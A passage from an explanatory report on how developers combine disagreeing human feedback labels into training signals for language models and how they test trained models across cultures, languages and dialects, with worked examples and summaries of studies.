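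The NUTMEG method estimates a separate true label for each group and lowers a rater's reliability estimate only when the rater departs from their own group's label. In a simulation, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one true label for everyone. But everyone in a simulated group held the same view, as NUTMEG assumes. People in real groups disagree with each other, so NUTMEG may treat a dissenter as a careless rater.

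Repeating items avoids the problem because it compares raters only with themselves. Suppose attentive raters in both groups repeat their answers 92% of the time. A rater from group A who clicks at random on 48% of items will match the majority about 73% of the time, almost the same as an attentive member of group B, but will repeat their own answers only about 61% of the time. If passing requires 15 matching answers on 20 repeated items, more than 99% of attentive raters from either group would pass, compared with about 15% of raters who click at random this often. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, in *ARTICLE*, also judge raters by self-consistency rather than consensus, using a language model that learns from examples in its prompt.

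### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how removing inconsistent raters affects harm labels. For this test, they measured consistency within themes rather than on repeated items. They sorted PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme. They then divided it by the variance of that person's scores on the same number of prompts, drawn at random from all the prompts the person rated. A low ratio means that the person scored prompts on the same theme alike, which the researchers took as a sign of stable preferences.

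People with below-median ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than people with above-median ratios. The paper describes this difference as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. But if the two halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm score was above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when they used only the consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they used only the inconsistent half. The 17 prompts alone would be 18.6% of the total if the test covered about 91 prompts, and the two counts together would be 18.6% if it covered about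 150. In the second case, removing inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of prompts.

The filter probably removed more than noise, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme includes requests for advice on protecting children online and requests for ways to win their trust to abuse them. A rater who gives the protective requests 5 and the abusive ones 100 looks less consistent than one who gives every prompt 90, despite having read them more carefully.

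The scale itself may also link strictness to consistency. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 95 have a variance of at most 475, while scores that average 50 can have a variance of up to 2,500. Comparing each person with their own usual spread only partly corrects for this.

The filter gave stricter raters more influence. It doesn't seem to have disproportionately removed any demographic group, because age, ethnicity, politics and personality hardly predicted the ratio. However, a sample of about 100 people could miss small effects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Showing the same people some prompts twice would be a better test of the filter. If the lenient raters repeated their scores as reliably as the strict ones, removing them would have discarded opinions rather than errors.

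## Turning disagreeing labels into a training signal

Raters will still disagree after a developer has removed the errors it can find, so training requires an aggregation rule, a method for combining their labels into one signal. Every training pipeline has such a rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Training one reward model on all the comparisons together is an aggregation rule, and it can undo much of the benefit of recruiting a representative group of raters.

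### From a 69% majority to a 99.9% answer

In the example of the grieving user, 90% of group A (70% of the population) and 20% of group B preferred answer 1, so 69% of comparisons from a representative pool favour it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these comparisons best when the reward gap between the answers is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. With raters only from group A, the gap would have been ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the wider pool makes a large difference at this stage.

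The developer then tunes the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually its own starting version. The size of the penalty is β. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the model that best meets this objective:

probability of an answer ∝ (probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β)

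If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model gives answer 1 with probability σ(gap/β). With β = 1, that is σ(0.80), or 69%, which matches the split among the raters. With β = 0.1, it is σ(8.0), or over 99.9%.

A model tuned only on group A's labels would give answer 1 in 90% of cases with β = 1, and practically always with β = 0.1. The two pools therefore lead to almost the same model when the penalty is small. Group B's labels shrink the reward gap, but users from group B still get answer 1 almost every time, so the model can fail to represent them even when the pool of raters is representative.

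In practice, training may stop before it reaches the model the formula describes, and a reference model rarely gives two answers equal probability. If the reference model already gave answer 1 in 80% of cases, the tuned model would give it in 90% of cases, even with β = 1.

The table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer under four policies.

| What the model does | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
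|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives answer 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Gives answer 1 69% of the time | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each group its own favourite | 90% | 80% | 87% |

A model that copies the population's split, as in the second row, pleases fewer people than one that always gives the majority's answer. It pleases a random user 57% of the time, which is also how often two random raters from the mixed pool agree (the pool's pairwise agreement), because the model answers like a randomly drawn rater.

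Whether the second row is a failure depends on the developer's goal. Wu and Bodhwani separate three goals that researchers often confuse. A model can match how often each view occurs in a population (the second row), follow whichever perspective a user specifies (close to the fourth), or cover the range of views that people hold, for example by suggesting both a counsellor and time with family in one answer. They found only four works that met their criteria and pursued the third goal, though it may be the most natural one for a question about grief.

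### Combining the labels on each item

Suppose a developer has thousands of prompts that divide people exactly as this one does, and five randomly chosen raters compare the answers to each. The choice of rule greatly changes the reward gap.

| Rule | Reward gap | What it assumes | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating, or use soft labels | 0.80 | Each rater's view counts equally | Groups in proportion to their size |
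| Majority vote | 1.54 | The minority is mistaken | The largest group |
| Consensus only | 4.00 | Contested items are faulty | The largest group, on the few items left |
| Average score | Depends on the scores | Everyone uses the scale alike | People who give extreme scores |

Answer 1 wins about 82% of the five-person votes, so majority voting nearly doubles the gap. Adding raters widens it further, because a larger panel is more likely to side with the overall majority. A developer wants this for 17 times 24, where the minority has made a mistake. But for the grief prompt, the developer would be paying for extra raters while recording group B's view less often.

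A consensus rule keeps only the items on which all five raters agree. About 16% of the items remain, and the raters chose answer 1 on 98% of those. The gap in log-odds is exactly five times 0.80, because the chance that all five raters choose a given answer is the chance that one does, raised to the fifth power. The rule also removes most of the items on divisive subjects, which leaves the reward model little to learn from on those subjects.

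Averaging needs scores instead of choices. Say group A, which is 70% of people, scores answer 1 at 4 out of 5 and answer 2 at 3, while group B scores them at 1 and 5. The averages are 3.1 and 3.6, so answer 2 wins even though most people prefer answer 1. This is reasonable if group B really does care more, but some people use the ends of the scale more freely, and averaging also rewards exaggeration.

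A soft label records that 69% of raters chose answer 1, and training then pulls the predicted probability towards 69%. Keeping every rating as a separate example has the same effect, because the losses for 69 votes for answer 1 and 31 for answer 2 add up to 100 times the soft-label loss. The only difference is that items with more raters count for more. Neither method protects group B from the tuning step, where a gap of 0.80 between the answers' scores can still lead the model to give answer 1 with 99.9% probability.

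### Training on agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether developers should prefer comparisons on which raters agree. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range of agreement, and one was chosen at random.

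The reward model trained on the balanced range of agreement predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. Since all the sets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the held-out comparisons were a random sample, which probably resembled the balanced set more than either extreme.

The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' judgements of news summaries. The balanced set gave a higher correlation on whether a summary picked out the important content (0.74 against 0.51), while the high-agreement set gave a higher correlation on whether it was faithful to the facts (0.75 against 0.35). So the best mix depends on the quality a developer wants the reward model to learn.

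Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that raters agree when one summary is plainly worse. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns to spot obvious faults, but not to choose between two decent answers. This is a good reason not to train only on comparisons where raters agree. Their explanation is less informative about the grief prompt, because raters with the same values can disagree about two summaries of similar quality.

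*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tried something close to soft labels. It trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher by a margin that grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The margin is 1 if all ten voters agree, 0.4 for a 7–3 split and 0 for a 5–5 split. At 5–5, training still treats the recorded choice as correct, whereas a soft label would pull the two scores together.

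Human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers instead ran Llama-3 70B ten times on each comparison. On 106 test prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of how votes would split rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is promising but small, and it was measured against three people's guesses about how ten others would vote.

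### Five rules compared

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the fullest direct comparison of aggregation rules in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. A small model without safety training wrote the 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, so some were vile. Each answer had about three raters. They gave different scores in 85% of cases, though this counts a 4 and a 5 as different.

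The researchers combined the toxicity ratings using five different rules and used DPO to train seven models, with between one and 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table compares these scores with those of the models before DPO and shows how many labels each rule left before the researchers formed training pairs. The label count for the consensus rule is an estimate based on the 85% disagreement rate.

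| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score per answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that keeping it is about 53% more effective than majority voting, but their numbers support a narrower conclusion.

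Using consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping every rating, which alone could explain its poor result. The number of labels may also explain why keeping every rating beat using one rater's score. The single scores are roughly a one-in-three sample of the same ratings, with a similar mix of opinions, so the main difference was the number of ratings per answer. The extra ratings might have helped by showing which answers divide people or just by providing more training examples, but the experiment can't show which.

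Averaging beat majority voting with the same number of labels, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference. Averaging also erases disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, so its advantage is probably that every rating affects the result. With three raters and five possible scores, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, according to the extended version of the study (2025). On those answers, "majority vote" meant picking a rater's score at random, which fits the nearly identical results for majority voting and random selection. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting with few raters and many options, but weak evidence that a model benefits from seeing disagreement.

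The AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, might have produced the differences if it gives better scores to bland or evasive answers and longer training makes answers blander. Equal harshness towards every model would cancel out in the comparisons. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, though with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The judge probably didn't create a gap as large as the one between −0.242 and −0.039. The larger problem is that it applied one standard of toxicity to everything, so a lower score doesn't show that the people who had been in the minority liked the new answers better.

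The study also compared rating scales. Training on the five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. Raters used only the five-point scale. The researchers created the shorter scales afterwards by merging scores, and dropped the neutral ones for the two-point version. The comparison shows that discarding detail weakens the signal, so five-point ratings are worth keeping once a developer has them. It doesn't show which scale to offer raters, because people given only "toxic" and "not toxic" might have thought differently about the choice.

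### Pooled comparisons as an election

Pooling comparisons between two answers favours the one most raters prefer, but with three or more answers the result can be surprising. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another available answer.

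Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often in the data than the reward model predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted average win rate matches its real one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores rank answers by their real average win rates.

Extending the grief example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 70% of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, and the other 30% rank them 2, 3, 1. Answer 1 wins 70% of its comparisons. Answer 2 wins 30% of its comparisons with answer 1 and all of those with answer 3, an average of 65%, so answer 1 comes first.

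The result changes if we add an answer 4, which the first group ranks last and the second group ranks just above answer 1. Answer 1 still wins 70% of its comparisons, but answer 2 now wins 77% because it always beats answer 4. The reward model will score answer 2 highest, although 70% of people still prefer answer 1 and nobody changed how they rank the original answers.

Answer 1 in this example is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the known weaknesses of Borda-like rules. That failure isn't always bad. Answer 2 is everyone's first or second choice, while answer 1 is the last choice of 30% of people, so the minority does better here than under a head-to-head vote. But answer 2 won because of the weak fourth answer, not because the developer decided to favour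 compromise.

The result is even more fragile in an example from Shirali and colleagues. Two equally large groups favour different answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the answers that raters compare. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the other two DPO favours, even with unlimited data. The choice of answers to show raters therefore affects which answer DPO favours, as well as which preferences raters can express.

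Another consequence, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 70% in the four-answer example falsely ranked answer 2 last, answer 2's average would fall to 30% and answer 1 would come first again. Paid raters seldom know enough about other people's votes to try this, but an organised group on a public voting site might.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another, and there are far too many possible answers to list on an ordinary ballot. The Borda result is therefore a guide to which way pooling pushes a model, not an exact prediction.

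Mixing criteria causes the same problem as mixing people, because the reward model gets no information about which criterion a rater applied. When Ali and colleagues trained with DPO on toxicity alone, toxicity fell by 0.243. When they pooled those pairs with pairs chosen for emotional awareness, toxicity fell by only 0.159, and emotional awareness was hardly better than after training on either quality separately. Raters had also scored 21% of the emotionally aware answers as toxic, so the two sets of pairs sometimes conflicted.

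### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on everyone's choices, it will mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

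A developer might prefer to maximise the average reward, which takes strength of preference into account. In the two-group example, the reward gap is 2.20 for group A and −1.39 for group B, so the average weighted by group size is 1.12. Pooling the comparisons gives a gap of 0.80. Answer 1 ranks higher under both methods, but in other cases the two methods can rank the answers differently.

In a hypothetical population, 70% of people moderately prefer answer 1 and choose it 75% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer answer 2 and choose answer 1 only 1% of the time. Answer 1 gets 52.8% of the pooled choices, but the average reward gap is −0.61, which favours answer 2. If everyone instead had a 52.8% chance of choosing answer 1, the pooled data would look the same, but the average reward would favour answer 1.

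A developer cannot distinguish these two populations using anonymous data, however much it collects. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any population with at least two kinds of people, as long as the probability of choosing an answer changes smoothly with the difference in reward. Recording who gave each label helps, and they show that even a second comparison from the same rater allows a better approximation of the average reward. A developer that deletes rater identifiers before training therefore loses information it cannot recover later, though it could replace names with random codes instead.

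The average reward also has a weakness, which is that it measures how much raters care by how consistently they choose. A person may choose the same answer every time because the choice is easy, even if they don't care much about it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction a training method can lose by using only comparisons between answers. They represent each person's satisfaction with each answer as a utility between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces. A distortion of 2 means that the model could provide only half the best achievable average utility.

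The result depends on k, a measure of how closely people's choices follow their utilities (the paper calls it β, but β already means the penalty here). A person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(k × (utility of x − utility of y)). With k = 5, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time.

If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2 for some population. With k = 5, the exact bound is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best possible average. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case distortion is at least about k when the model can move away from the reference model without limit. When training keeps the model close to the reference model, as in practice, their worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k.

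An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion stays at about k/2 in both settings. This is an advantage in theory, but the figures are for the worst-case population, and a typical one might lose very little under any method. Nash learning also wouldn't help group B. Answer 1 wins 69% of the votes, so without a limit on how far training can move the model, the method gives everyone answer 1.

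### Modelling raters and groups

All the rules so far produce one score per answer. A developer can instead predict how different people would judge an answer and combine the predictions later, when the choice of weights is easier to see.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict individual raters' labels. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, and the system combines the predicted votes of raters who fit it. Answer 1 would be expected to get 67% of the vote from a jury of eight people from group A and four from group B, and 49% from a jury of five from group A and seven from group B. The expected vote splits evenly when 43% of the jury comes from group A. The developer still has to decide who should count, but must state that choice openly, and anyone can test how a different jury would change the result.

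The weak point is predicting each rater's labels. The system needs enough labels from each rater to learn their habits, and a rater's demographic group is a weak predictor of most individual labels. If the system predicts group B's members poorly, a jury of them may just repeat the majority's view and present it as group B's.

A less demanding option is to predict how widely opinions of an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's early feedback data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected answers on which the two criteria conflicted, even without data on which criterion each rater had used. Marking down answers with a wide spread of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed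 to get around a model's safety training. For the grief prompt, though, the developer would learn from a wide spread only that people differ, not who wants which answer.

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps information about how groups disagree. Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on women's ratings 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

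These differences are three to five points out of 100, smaller than most of the differences between aggregation rules. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower. This can happen because DPO learns from which answers a person rates above others, so rating every answer generously has no effect on training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models by its own standard of emotional awareness. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not that Black users would find the models trained on White participants' ratings more sensitive.

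The paper's headline figures for the ratings also need careful reading. It reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but the extended version shows that the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would.

Agreement within each of these groups was low, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so a group's reward model still conflicts with the preferences of many of its members. In the grief example, giving group B its favourite answer disappoints 20% of its members.

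Some groups are too small or too hard to reach for this approach. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an existing survey with nationally representative samples from 92 countries. It turns the survey answers into synthetic preference comparisons that a developer can use to train a model towards a country's values. This solves much of the recruitment problem. But the respondents gave opinions about life and society, so the comparisons depend on a language model's uncertain predictions of what those opinions imply about a chatbot's answers.

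Separate rewards also require the developer to know which one to use for each user. Giving each group its favourite answer satisfied 87% of people in the example, but only if every user's group was identified correctly. If identification were imperfect but equally accurate for both groups, it would have to be right about 76% of the time to match the 69% satisfied by giving everyone answer 1. Guessing someone's mourning customs from their name would also offend many people, so asking what kind of support they want is usually better. For some questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together, a developer has good reason to give every group the same answer.

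### Protecting the worst-off group

If the model has to treat everyone alike, a developer can still try to keep most of the dissatisfaction from falling on one group. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, learns a separate reward for each group and then trains one model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

In the example, a model that gives answer 1 with probability q satisfies a share 0.1 + 0.8q of group A and 0.8 − 0.6q of group B. The lower share is highest when the two are equal, at q = 0.5, so the best policy under this rule gives each answer half the time and satisfies 50% of each group. Compared with always giving answer 1, group B gains 30 points, group A loses 40, and overall satisfaction falls from 69% to 50%.

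That calculation doesn't use the sizes of the groups. If group B were 3% of the population, the rule would still choose the even mix, and overall satisfaction would fall from 88% to 50%. Few developers would accept that drop for a matter of taste. The rule is easier to defend when the smaller group faces serious harm, as the poorer students do in the Pell Grant example. The result also depends on who defines the groups, because a group that nobody has listed can't be counted as the worst off.

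Comparing rewards instead of shares of satisfied people creates a technical problem, because raters' comparisons determine only the gap between a group's scores, not their level. If group A's scores for the two answers are 2.20 and 0, and group B's are 0 and 1.39, the lowest score for each answer is 0, so they tie. Adding 1 to both of group B's scores makes answer 1 win, while adding 1 to both of group A's scores instead makes answer 2 win.

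Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. This rules out max-min on raw rewards, but a developer can still protect a minority by fixing a common zero point, using satisfaction shares as above, or giving the smaller group more weight in the average. Each of these needs a reason from outside the data. But a developer that reports only the average may never notice who loses out. In PRISM, choosing models by White Americans' ratings seemed to raise average satisfaction while leaving other people worse off.

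### When several answers are acceptable

Comparisons can exaggerate disagreement, because a rater who likes both answers still has to choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer separately as acceptable or not. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence. People may answer 1957 or 1963 depending on where they live, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

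The study covered 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each had three AI-written answers and three judges. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more judges. A rule that keeps a single winner would drop the other acceptable answers, and Chua and colleagues argue that this makes them look like failures. A larger or more diverse sample wouldn't fix this, since the rule would still keep only one answer.

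The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% is therefore evidence that people accept many answers, but not that particular answers suit particular outlooks. The written reasons are better evidence of that link. In one case, all three judges accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

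Chua and colleagues also report that single-winner voting made one position look dominant. It won on 57 of the 107 prompts, while the other two won on 36 and 14. But 44 of the prompts had no unique winner, so some of that lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

Their method of asking is still useful because it supplies information that comparisons leave out. In the grief example, 80% of group B prefer answer 2. If most of them would also be content with answer 1, giving everyone answer 1 does little harm. If all of them would find it cold or insulting, the same policy badly fails 24% of the population. The reward gap is 0.80 in both cases, so a developer who collected only comparisons couldn't tell them apart.

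## Testing how the trained model works across cultures

After training a model on people's feedback, a developer still has to test how well it works for people who gave none. A model generalises across cultures if it works about as well for groups outside the rater pool as for groups inside it.

A developer can test how a model works across cultures in several ways. Suppose someone in Lagos writes to a chatbot in Nigerian English about a death in the family. The developer could test whether the model understands the message, whether its opinions resemble those of Nigerians, whether its judgments about what is harmful match theirs, and whether the person is satisfied with the answer. A model could understand Nigerian English perfectly and still give advice that most Nigerians would find cold.

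### Accuracy in other languages and dialects

Understanding is the easiest of these to test, because the correct answer is the same for everyone. The cleanest method is to ask the same question in two varieties of a language, so that only the wording changes. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes one such test, ReDial, which has more than 1,200 reasoning problems in both Standard English and African American English. Models were unreliable on the African American English versions.

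Differences between languages can be larger. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), which tests models on questions about images, found that accuracy averaged 8.3 points higher in English than in Hindi, though models did better in Hindi on one of the five tasks. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked models for statistics about Nigeria, with 100 questions per language. The six frontier models did best in English, then in Nigerian Pidgin, then in Hausa and Igbo, and worst in Yorùbá. Mistral Large 3 got 17% right in English, 14% in Pidgin, 7% in Hausa and 2% in both Igbo and Yorùbá. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the gap between English and Pidgin, but not the one between English and Yorùbá.

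Even in English, that model missed most of the facts, so language can't be its only problem. The researchers added a condition in which the question stayed in the Nigerian language but the model answered in English. If accuracy recovers, the model understood the question and knew the fact but couldn't express it in that language. They also tested two small models that other developers had adapted to Nigerian languages. These did far worse than the frontier models, so learning a country's languages doesn't by itself teach a model facts about the country.

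A developer would learn more about whether a model understands speakers of different English dialects by checking whether it does what they asked than by testing whether it can identify or write their dialects. People often understand an email without knowing where the writer comes from. *DialectLLM* (2026) argues, however, that a model can't reliably understand a user if it can't tell whether they speak Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. It found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify and write English dialects.

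### GlobalOpinionQA

Opinions have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in national surveys. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced the best-known test, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, they take the probability that the model gives each option and the share of people in a country who chose it, then calculate:

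similarity = 1 − √JSD, where JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the model's probability for an option, q is the country's share for that option, m is the average of the two, and Σ is the sum over the options. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all questions.

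One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. Anthropic's model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If all the other respondents chose democracy, the model's similarity is 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians.

Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it how someone from Russia would answer brought its answers closer to Russian opinion on average, but sometimes produced a caricature. When asked to answer as a Russian would, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians gave that answer, as did about 31% of Americans.

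Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the answers closer to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Later studies disagree about this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the language can significantly improve the match with opinions in the corresponding country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) concludes from earlier work that language changes a model's answers without aligning them with its speakers' values.

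The similarity score can also mislead. A model that answered the democracy question at random, with even odds, would score 0.92 with Americans and 0.70 with Russians. Both scores are higher than the real model's, and the random answers would seem more American than Russian only because Americans were more evenly split.

A deeper weakness is that the surveys cover life and politics, not assistants. Someone who puts the economy before democracy may still want a chatbot to give both sides. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these surveys for language models and that readers should interpret the results cautiously.

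### How much the wording matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions and varied only the presentation. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

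They also looked at an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked the countries when they forced it to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the problem for 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used ten survey questions that place countries on a map of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions of values. For each model and question, they calculated:

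noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the model-question pairs. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved another model.

Yet all ten models placed on the map landed on its self-expression side. These results are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it is high whenever the models resemble one another. The survey can't reliably show which models are more Western than others, but it can still show a lean they all share. The other two models refused too many questions to be placed, and one of them was the only model built for Arabic.

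A developer who uses survey questions should therefore ask each one in several wordings and report the range of results. The developer should also state the date of the survey data. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on 40 countries, and its title suggests that models may place a country correctly today while misrepresenting how its values have changed.

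### Advice, safety and satisfaction

Asking a model for advice is closer to how people use chatbots than giving it a survey. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored models' advice on personal dilemmas and found that Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards individualism to almost the same degree, and Gemini somewhat less. The models' advice nearly always stressed autonomy, and gave little weight to family in dilemmas about religion and marriage. But another AI model did the scoring, and an individualist answer isn't necessarily a bad one, since someone asking how to refuse an arranged marriage may want that kind of advice.

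Safety tests need labels from local people. A developer can compare the model's decisions with those labels and count how many harmful requests it accepted and how many harmless ones it refused. General tests may miss local problems. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tested five models with downloadable weights. All five refused every harmful prompt in a set written in Indian languages, but their scores on a test of safety in India's digital public services ranged from 20% to 100%.

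Researchers can also check which raters a model's judgements resemble. Lai and colleagues found that four small models' judgements of harmful content consistently diverged from those of raters in sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest the models' pretraining data is the likely cause. But the models had later been trained to follow instructions, and the comparison can't rule out that training as the cause.

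To measure satisfaction, a developer has to ask users who weren't in the rater pool. OpenAI partly did this when it tested InstructGPT on new raters, but they came from the same suppliers as the old ones. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to test how well reward models predict people's choices in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. This takes little effort because the choices have already been collected. But it tests only the reward model, and people may still dislike the answers of a language model trained with it.

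Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, explain why equal error rates may not mean equal harm. They interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and found that people in poorer regions tended to use language models for more ambitious work, sometimes in place of scarce lawyers, teachers or journalists. A wrong legal answer is more dangerous if no lawyer will check it. None of the companies they spoke with said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

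### Before and after training: the 2024 study

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied when such differences appear during training. They compared nine models from two families, Llama 2 and Mistral. Two were base models, trained only to predict text. The other seven came from later stages, either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or preference tuning, such as RLHF or DPO. These models are now far out of date, but the study is still relevant because it looked at the stages separately.

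To test dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, and the gap between dialects was about 1 percentage point. After the later training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

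Most of that gap came from supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this stage added to the Mistral base model in its two versions.

| Dialect | Mistral SFT | OpenChat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American English | +29.3 | +36.3 |
| Nigerian English | +20.3 | +27.9 |
| Indian English | +15.2 | +20.3 |

Everyone gained, but Americans gained 14 to 16 points more than Indians. Preference tuning changed the results much less. It significantly improved one Mistral model's results in American English but had no significant effect on the other.

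The small gap at the start may also understate how much the models' understanding differed between dialects. If a model fails at least nine times in ten in every dialect, its scores can't differ much, even if it understands one dialect better than another. Fine-tuning taught the models to play the game, and may have exposed a difference that pretraining had already created. The groups' transcripts also came from different conversations, so some could have been harder than others.

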